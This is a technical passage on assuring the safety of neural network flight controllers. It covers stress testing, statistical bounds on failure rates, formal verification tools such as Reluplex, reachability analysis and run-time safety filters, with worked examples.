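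On a small grid puzzle, 33 checks were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Pranger and colleagues also used a model with 25,517 states to test drone navigation policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay within its boundaries with at least 95% probability. At the two highest of five noise settings, which represent the effect of wind, the method found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed.

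Larger models require shortcuts. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss an unsafe state in a group whose tested members all pass. The descent vehicle's model would have 50 million states if altitude, velocity and flight path angle were each divided into 100 levels, over 50 one-second steps. The levels could also hide the points where the command jumps from one angle to another. Even a complete result applies only to the model, so a wrong assumption about the wind would invalidate the result.

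### Test suites for more than one policy

A search aimed at one policy may find little of relevance to the next version, because retraining can move the weaknesses. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore select tests that should challenge any policy for the same task. Each test is a starting situation with fixed random numbers. They run it on $m$ separately trained policies and calculate its difficulty:

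$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x,\pi_j) & \text{if at least one policy passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$O(x,\pi_j)$ is 1 if policy $\pi_j$ fails the test and 0 if it passes. Requiring at least one policy to pass excludes impossible tests, which don't measure a policy's quality. Impossible tests can be common. When Betten and colleagues used an existing search tool, MDPFuzz, to collect failures of a single policy in the game Space Invaders, they could confirm only 38% of the tests as solvable.

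To keep the suite varied, the method sorts tests into cells by how differently the policies behave and how confident the policies are, then keeps the hardest test in each cell. The experiments used 15 policies to select tests in four small games and another 20 to evaluate the selected tests. Among tests from MDPFuzz, those selected this way had average failure rates about 5 to 17 percentage points higher than those chosen from one policy's failures. Adding more policies to the selection group brought diminishing improvements.

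Such a suite would give developers a quick check on each retrained controller, as long as they keep the tests out of training. But a test that every policy fails gets a score of zero, even if a better policy could pass it. All the policies came from the same training algorithm, so the suite would leave out tests that expose a weakness they all share. For the descent vehicle, testers could use optimal control to check whether a successful trajectory exists before discarding a test that every policy fails. They would also need a longer test, because Betten and colleagues counted only failures within the first ten steps.

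### Why search results do not give a failure rate

Each search made 2,000 attempts from one starting point and counted as successful if any attempt ended in a near collision, so 18 successful searches out of 100 do not mean that 18% of encounters end in one. Lee and colleagues cite tests of a later ACAS X version on almost 6 million simulated encounters, where about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near collision, roughly a thousandth of the searches' success rate. That success rate also rises with computing time, even though the software being tested stays the same.

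The number of failures a search finds also doesn't measure how much more often one system would fail in service than another. In the side-by-side comparison, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting points in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each starting point. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed, or 1.4 times as many. But the 28 runs came from 10 starting points and the 39 came from 22, or 2.2 times as many.

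The probability model does not give a failure rate either. One near collision had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Testers can compare such densities to judge which of several failures is more likely, but each density describes one exact path. A failure rate has to include every path that ends in a collision, and there may be many that differ only slightly from this one.

A rate also depends on which conditions the tests sample. On another set of encounters, the same later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.9% of cases, over 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use to predict reliability in use. An adversary deliberately chooses cases that are not representative.

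### What a clean series of runs can show

To estimate a rate, testers run the frozen controller in conditions drawn at random from its intended use. Suppose that each run fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The probability that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

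The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded up. If the true failure rate were above this limit, more than 95% of such series would contain at least one failure.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% |

The 14% limit for the drone's still-air flights comes from the first row. The formula requires independent runs, so 20 flights on the same calm afternoon provide much less evidence than 20 flights on randomly chosen days. If testers find a failure and retrain the controller, they have to start counting again.

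The same reasoning applies to a series with failures. Take a delivery vehicle that must succeed in at least 60% of trials and succeeds in 602 out of 1,000. The observed rate is 60.2%, which appears to meet the requirement. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the success rate $p_L$ at which a result this good would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=602}^{1000} \binom{1000}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{1000-i} = 0.05$$

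This gives a lower limit of about 57.6%, so the trials do not show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would get 602 or more successes about 46% of the time. The vehicle would need about 626 successes to raise the lower limit to 60%. If its true rate is 60.2%, testers would need roughly 160,000 trials to confirm that it exceeds 60%.

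### One failure in a billion hours

For hazards that can arise at any moment, engineers usually set a limit on the failure rate per hour. At a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the probability of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ requires about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft, although the requirement formally excludes software faults. Showing this rate by testing would take about $3 \times 10^9$ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

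Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing cannot establish such rates. Their example is a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

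Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to examine whether developers could avoid the wait by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate after each repair. From this line, they estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

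Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures can rule this out. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk.

### Accelerated simulation

Simulation can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. Ten thousand simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete $3 \times 10^9$ hours in 300 hours. Butler and Finelli did consider accelerated testing, but concluded that it helps only slow systems. Their expected test time is:

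$$D_t \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P_{\text{sys}}}$$

$R$ is the time to test one input, $K$ is the number of inputs per hour, $t$ is the mission time in hours and $P_{\text{sys}}$ is the permitted probability of failure per mission. A flight controller needs at least about ten inputs a second, and engineers cannot reduce this number. Butler and Finelli also expected $R$ to be no shorter than the real execution time, because real-time software tends to use the full capacity of its computer and testers must also check each answer.

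That second point is weaker for a small neural network in a simple simulation, where a program can detect a crash automatically. But the simulated hours then bound the real failure rate only if the simulator reproduces every cause of failure at the correct frequency, which is a very strong assumption. If a real gust pattern missing from the simulator causes a failure once in a million hours, the controller could pass $3 \times 10^9$ simulated hours and still fail 1,000 times as often as the target allows.

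### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the tests and then corrects for this in the calculation. Lee and colleagues list it among the existing ways to speed up the discovery of rare failures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

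$F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio $p/q$ reduces the weight of conditions that the tests include too often. On average, the estimate equals the true rate if the tests can produce every condition that causes a failure.

Suppose a severe gust occurs on one flight in 10,000 and testers include one in half of their 1,000 runs. Each run with a gust has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 100 of these runs fail and all the others succeed, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 runs on average to find one failure.

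The method requires testers to know how often severe gusts occur. If severe gusts are ten times as common as assumed, the failures they cause are too. Testers also have to know which conditions are dangerous, and adaptive stress testing can help by suggesting conditions to sample more heavily.

However, importance sampling does little to rule out failures in conditions that nobody suspected. In the example, the 500 runs without a gust had no failures, so the failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 0.6%. That is 300 times the estimated rate of failures from gusts, and almost every real flight has no severe gust. The estimate of 2 in 100,000 therefore covers gust failures well but is not a safe upper limit on all failures.

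### Bayesian use of earlier evidence

Bayesian methods express what testers know about a controller before running it as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then update that distribution with the test results. If all failure rates start out equally likely, $n$ runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, almost the same as the non-Bayesian limit. A much lower limit requires stronger evidence from before the tests.

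Suppose that experts are 99% confident that a controller never fails in its operating envelope, and claim nothing about the other 1%. After $n$ clean runs, the least favourable assumption is that a faulty controller fails in about one run in $n$, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up and a much lower one would do less harm. The probability that the next run fails is then at most about:

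$$\frac{x}{e\,n}$$

Here $x$ is the initial doubt, 0.01, and $e$ is 2.718. After 1,000 clean runs, this is about 4 in a million. Without the experts' evidence, the 95% upper limit after the same tests is 3 in 1,000. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gain is large. Reaching $10^{-9}$ per run would still take about 3.7 million clean runs.

The 99% is the weak point. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of safety claims because certainty is rarely possible. Experts can point to traceable requirements or a proof for a short conventional program, but they have much less reason to believe that a network trained by trial and error never fails. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* develops conservative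 reasoning of this kind and suggests that its results can caution against bolder claims made on weaker grounds.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the highest levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way. Statistical testing can still be worthwhile for less extreme targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

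### From a system target to a model target

Safety requirements usually apply to a whole aircraft or one of its functions, while developers measure the accuracy of a model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive one from the other. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network searches camera images for the sign, and simple software determines whether to confirm each detection.

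Pai starts with a limit of $10^{-3}$ malfunctions per flight hour for the warning function. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, divides this limit among the components. The sign detector may miss a sign in at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. It has 12 images in which to find the sign, and the software confirms a detection if the network finds the sign in at least six of them. The detector therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the requirement is:

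$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i\,(1-p)^{12-i} \le 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

This holds for $p$ up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten can thus meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000. Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the network's error rate to within half of that margin.

Successive camera images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Dirt on the lens, for example, may hide the sign in all 12. In the extreme case, a network would miss either every image of a sign or none. It could then meet the 10% requirement and still fail in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. Pai defends the independence assumption as a way to set requirements, but insists that testers use realistic, correlated images to verify them. Testers should therefore also test complete taxi operations.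 Showing directly that a network meets the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ limit would take about 15,000 independent operations without a miss.

A controller's errors are even less independent, because each command affects the next observation. For the descent vehicle, a target for the whole descent makes more sense. Suppose the controller is needed on one flight in a million, and failed descents may cause at most one loss in a billion flights. The controller may then fail in at most one emergency in 1,000. About 3,000 simulated descents without a failure would support that claim with 95% confidence, and running that many is practical. However, engineers would have to know how often emergencies occur, and the simulations would have to represent the altitudes, speeds and winds in which they happen. For a controller that flies the aircraft throughout every flight, the limit would remain one loss in a billion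 flights.

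## Mathematical proof and run-time safety filters

No feasible number of test flights can confirm a limit of one loss in a billion flights, because each flight samples only one set of conditions. A mathematical proof can cover every condition in a stated region. Engineers can instead leave the policy unproved and add simpler components that stop it from doing harm. Both approaches need an exact definition of "safe", and most also need a model of the vehicle.

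### Proving a property of the network

The simplest proofs concern the network alone. They show that for every input $x$ in a region $X$, the output $f(x)$ stays within a permitted set $Y$:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

One requirement of this form is that a descent controller never command a negative angle of attack below 5 km. $X$ would contain every observation with an altitude between 3 and 5 km and time, velocity and flight path angle inside stated limits. The controller picks the highest-scoring of its 11 angles, so the proof must show that none of the five negative angles scores highest for any observation in $X$. The proof would show that the controller meets this one requirement, which traceability cannot show for a neural network.

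The basic method is bound propagation, which starts from the range of the inputs and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

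Suppose that $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and that $y$ must never exceed 1.5. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper limits gives $y \le 2$, which is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, although one of them is always zero.

Splitting the input range solves the problem. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1, so the requirement holds over the whole range. If the limit had been 0.8, the tool could have reported $x = 0.9$ as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

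Splitting takes a lot of computation because each ReLU neuron has two possible states. A network with $n$ such neurons can require up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that a proof can succeed with far fewer cases. They studied ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system that recommends turns for unmanned aircraft. Its recommendations originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a concern for certified flight computers with little memory, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

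Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the recommendations, which are no turn or a turn to either side at 1.5° or 3° per second. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a network could still give wrong outputs at inputs between the tested ones.

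The tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two states only after five repairs have failed. After about 10% of the neurons had been split, the bounds often fixed the states of all the others. Splitting 30 neurons gives at most about a billion cases, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ from splitting all 300. None of the four general-purpose logic solvers in the comparison answered more than two of eight simple questions within a four-hour limit.

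Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that the networks do not recommend unnecessary turns, do not give inconsistent advice in certain regions, and do not recommend strong turns while a loss of vertical separation is still far off. An aircraft following advice with all these useful properties could still collide. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, which could lead to a false proof. Checking the accumulated error every 5,000 steps made this less likely but did not rule it out.

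### What current tools can handle

An annual competition tracks the progress made since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

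The 2026 problems still include ACAS Xu, alongside much larger image classifiers such as VGGNet16. The standard VGGNet16 has about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a typical question about an image classifier concerns tiny changes to a single picture, while a useful proof about a controller has to cover its whole operating envelope.

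In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply an input that causes it. The organisers therefore detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Rounding can still make verification tools disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by up to $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not count against a competitor's proof. The same problem arises when a flight computer rounds differently from the verification tool.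 Engineers can allow for the difference by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, provided they know how large it can be.

### Proving that the closed loop stays safe

To show that a vehicle never reaches an unsafe state, engineers have to analyse the policy together with a model of the vehicle. Reachability analysis starts with a set $R_0$ of possible starting states and calculates where each step can lead:

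$$R_{k+1} = \{F(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_k\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $F$ is the vehicle model, which gives the next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for every step the analysis covers. The exact sets quickly become too complicated to calculate, so tools use simpler, larger sets that are certain to contain them. A larger set can overlap the unsafe region even when no real trajectory enters it, so a failed proof does not establish whether the vehicle is dangerous.

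These errors can build up. Suppose a drone's height error lies between −1 and 1 m and its policy corrects half of the error at each step. The true range shrinks to ±0.5 m after one step. A crude tool records only that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so it allows for corrections in the wrong direction and calculates a range of ±1.5 m. After five steps, the true range is ±0.03 m and the calculated range is ±7.6 m. Better tools keep track of how the correction depends on the error, but they need more computation.

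Another difficulty with the descent vehicle would be that the tool has to follow both commands whenever the set of possible states straddles a point where the command changes. If this happened at all 50 steps, there would be about $10^{15}$ branches. Merging branches keeps the number down but makes the sets larger.

Researchers have completed closed-loop proofs for small collision avoidance networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that recommend turns and vertical manoeuvres respectively. It also cites a 2023 comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool was both complete (able to settle every question) and scalable. A closed-loop proof covers only the aircraft, pilots and winds in its model.

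### Storing a network's known errors

Christensen and colleagues use a simpler method for HCAS and VCAS. In both systems, a lookup table gives the right recommendation at every point on a grid of situations. They trained networks to reproduce the table, ran every grid point through them and stored the wrong answers in a second table. The system checks this second table first and runs the network only if the situation is not listed there. They call the combination a safety net. The safety net corrects individual answers, whereas a safety filter monitors the vehicle's state and takes over when necessary.

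| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points for each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct without the error table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger error table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's proposed objectives for machine learning. One of these objectives is to set limits on a network's error in situations outside its training data, and there are no such situations on the grid.

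Real aircraft fly between the grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest point. The guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. HCAS uses 41 values for each angle, which are about 9° apart if evenly spaced. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu divided the continuous input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to prove agreement throughout a box. This safety net fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time to loss of separation, which made the problem much smaller.

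The memory saving is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a 4 GiB table, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than the full ACAS X systems. At one byte per grid point, a plain table of the best recommendations would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding safety nets, which take 4.76 and 222.83 MiB. More compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain table could also use fewer bits per entry.

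The method also requires a known right answer for every situation, and nobody has such a list for the descent vehicle.

### Monitor, switching rule and backup controller

A safety filter needs no list of right answers, only a way to keep the vehicle out of danger. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex algorithm inside Reluplex. A monitor estimates the vehicle's state and predicts the effect of the learned controller's next command. A switching rule then either passes the command on or hands control to a simpler backup controller. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write one version of the rule as:

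$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{NN}} & \text{if the predicted state lies in } S_h \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{NN}}$ is the network's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the vehicle receives. $S_h$ is the set of states from which the vehicle can still stay safe. It excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but a crash is already unavoidable.

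Take a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, with a backup controller that brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs is:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. With an instant reaction, the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. If the filter and brakes take 0.2 s to react, it travels 2 m before braking and needs 12 m in total. At 11 m from the obstacle, the vehicle is undamaged but already outside $S_h$.

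The 12 m depends on accurate measurements and good brakes:

| Conditions, all with a 0.2 s reaction | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions correct | 12.0 m |
| Obstacle 1 m closer than measured | 13.0 m |
| True speed 11 m/s instead of 10 m/s | 14.3 m |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | 14.5 m |
| All three errors together | 18.3 m |

If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a filter that switches to braking 12 m from the obstacle lets the vehicle hit it at about 4.5 m/s. A filter that switches at 18.3 m covers all three errors, but on most approaches it brakes more than 6 m too early.

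Braking distance gives an explicit definition of $S_h$ that designers can calculate in advance. For more complicated vehicles, the filter can simulate the backup controller from each predicted state and check whether the vehicle stays safe. Hamilton and colleagues did this for a pendulum, simulating up to 100 steps ahead. With this implicit method, designers don't have to work out the boundary of $S_h$, but it adds computation to every control cycle and depends on an accurate simulation.

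### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup is abrupt. Another kind of filter adjusts the learned controller's command just enough to keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the formula:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

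Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's unfiltered command. Each $h_i$ is a function of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and $\dot h_i$ is its rate of change. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. Under this barrier condition, the vehicle can approach the boundary only more and more slowly and cannot cross it.

For the braking vehicle with an instant reaction, $h$ is the distance left over after a full stop, $h = d - v^2/10$. If $u$ is the acceleration, then $\dot h = -v - vu/5$. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier condition becomes:

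$$u \le 5\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Distance at 10 m/s | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy commands −1 m/s² at 14 m, the filter changes the command to −3 m/s², but it would leave a command of −4 m/s² unchanged. A Simplex filter would have allowed the −1 m/s² and then braked fully at about 10 m, intervening later and more sharply. To account for the 0.2 s reaction time, designers would also subtract $0.2v$ from $h$.

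When a filter enforces several barrier conditions, there may be no command that satisfies them all. For example, the only way to avoid another aircraft might be a sharp turn that leaves the permitted airspace. In such cases, even this design needs a backup.

### Policies that come to rely on the filter

Designers can also run a filter during training, so that the policy explores without entering unsafe states. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out how filtering during training affects what a policy learns. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The team compared two training algorithms, four kinds of filter and several ways of using the filters, with ten random starts for each combination. They evaluated each final policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

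Some policies came to depend on the filter. In two-dimensional docking with the PPO algorithm and an implicit Simplex filter, 92% of runs succeeded with the filter on and 34% with it off. Whether a policy became dependent varied with its random starting weights. A small penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. In the same task, policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% of runs with the filter on and 46% with it off.

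A policy can depend heavily on its safety filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. In tests of an explicit Simplex filter, unpenalised policies docked in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But the filter intervened in about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the policies broke a safety limit about 155 times per run. Policies trained with the penalty needed only about one intervention per run and docked in 88% of runs with the filter on.

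Developers who train with a filter should count its interventions and repeat the tests with the filter off. Otherwise they may regard the policy and the filter as two layers of protection when the filter is preventing nearly all the unsafe actions. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for unsafe behaviour and no filter was consistently among the best approaches. They recommend training with both a filter and a penalty if exploration itself has to be safe. Their tasks had accurate state measurements, so the results provide no evidence about filters with noisy sensors.

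### Deciding when to deploy a parachute

Lazarus and colleagues tested their learned switching rule on a simulated six-rotor drone flying a planned route inside a geofence, a box of airspace it was not allowed to leave. A bad intervention could end the mission needlessly, because the backup turned off the rotors and deployed a parachute. Random winds pushed the unprotected drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights.

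The simulation had more than 250 variables, but the switching rule used only nine: three distances to the geofence, three speeds, two wind components and whether the parachute was already out. Lazarus and colleagues chose a linear formula instead of a neural network so that engineers could verify it. The training reward was −1 for leaving the box and $-\alpha$ for deploying the parachute (here $\alpha$ is a fixed penalty, not the barrier function). Ignoring discounting, deployment gives a higher expected reward when the chance of leaving exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mission continues until that chance exceeds 10%.

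Training failed at first because random exploration chose between "continue" and "deploy" at every step. With hundreds or thousands of steps per flight, the parachute opened on every flight, and the program had no completed missions to learn from. Training worked once it started from flights controlled by a hand-written rule that deployed the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. The learned rule then kept the drone inside the box more often than the hand-written one at the same deployment rate.

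The gain is plausible because a drone flying parallel to the boundary needs less protection than one heading straight at it. However, the experiment used only one route, and the parachute model slowed only vertical motion. A real parachute also drifts with the wind and could carry the drone out of the box even if it deployed in time, so the rule was probably trained with a better backup than the real one.

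### A test flight with three protective layers

Hobbs and colleagues applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard analysis method also used for the drone tests in wind, to a hypothetical flight test of a complete filtered system. A neural network would fly a modified F-16 or Learjet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A filter based on barrier conditions would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor would watch quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

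Much of the analysis concerns the filter, which must correct commands that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the range, without exceeding the limits of the airframe or the pilot's body. It must intervene only when necessary, and if it fails, it must alert the pilot and trigger an automatic handover. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to determine several numbers, including the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms, how often the filter must run, and how much noise and delay it must tolerate.

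The layers can also interfere with each other. A sharp turn by the filter to avoid the lead aircraft may exceed the envelope monitor's limits, and the monitor will then disconnect the filter and hand control to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. Designers must therefore keep the filter's corrections well inside those limits. The analysis also showed that the pilot might update the boundaries of the range during flight, so the system must check that the aircraft is far enough inside them before activating the filter.

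In the proposed design, the network, filter and envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. One wrong report about the lead aircraft could make the network steer towards it and the filter accept the path as safe. The requirements include plausibility checks on each report, but only the safety pilot can look out of the window, and an operational drone would have no pilot on board.

### Whether a filter removes the need to certify the policy

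Certifying only the filter is attractive because a short conventional program is much easier to trace to its requirements than a network. If the filter's guarantee holds for any command, developers can also retrain the policy without repeating the whole safety argument. ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, covers the use of run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

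A filter makes certification easier, but it shifts most of the work to other parts of the system. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger in time and always finishes its calculation before the deadline, that the state estimate is accurate enough, that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, and that the switch itself does not fail. If the filter's conditions leave out a hazard, engineers still need evidence that the policy itself avoids it. In the formation flight, for example, the filter does not keep the aircraft out of the leader's jet wash.

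How much the policy's reliability matters depends on the target accident rate. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours. To limit accidents to one in a billion hours, the filter may miss at most one dangerous command in a million. If engineers claim nothing about the policy, they must assume it could issue a dangerous command at any time. The filter and backup must then meet the one-in-a-billion limit by themselves, and testing alone cannot show that they do. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the policy and filter fail independently, which can be false if they share a sensor or if the policy was trained with the filter.

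False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose that a drone needs its parachute on one flight in 1,000, and that its monitor checks for danger ten times a second during ten-minute flights. With one false alarm per million checks, about 0.6% of flights end in an unnecessary deployment. In 10,000 flights, the parachute opens about 60 times unnecessarily and 10 times when the drone needs it. Each unnecessary deployment drops a drone somewhere its operator did not choose, perhaps onto a road. A better policy can stay further from the boundary, which lets designers use a less sensitive monitor, but it cannot prevent these false alarms itself.

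Filters suit vehicles with a simple safe fallback, such as a car that can stop or a drone that can land. The unpowered descent vehicle has no such fallback. Its backup would have to complete the descent from whatever altitude, speed and angle the learned controller had reached. In tests by Raz and colleagues, holding a wrong angle for five seconds late in the descent was enough to cause failure, so a late switch to an unsuitable backup could do the same. If engineers had a certified backup that could land from every such state, the learned controller would only need to offer a faster descent to be worth using. Without one, the filter has nothing safe to switch to, and engineers have to show that the learned controller itself is safe.

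## Timing on the target computer and trials with real vehicles

Most of the tests and proofs described so far examined a network in the software used to train it. An aircraft runs a different program on a different processor. Developers export the trained network to an exchange format, often round its weights to fewer digits, translate it into a language such as C and compile the result for the flight computer. Each step can change the network's commands or the time needed to compute them. Evidence about the trained network therefore applies to the compiled one only if someone shows that the two behave alike.

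### Differences between the trained and the installed network

The outputs can differ even without deliberate rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum of the first two numbers is rounded back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and two programs may add them in different orders.

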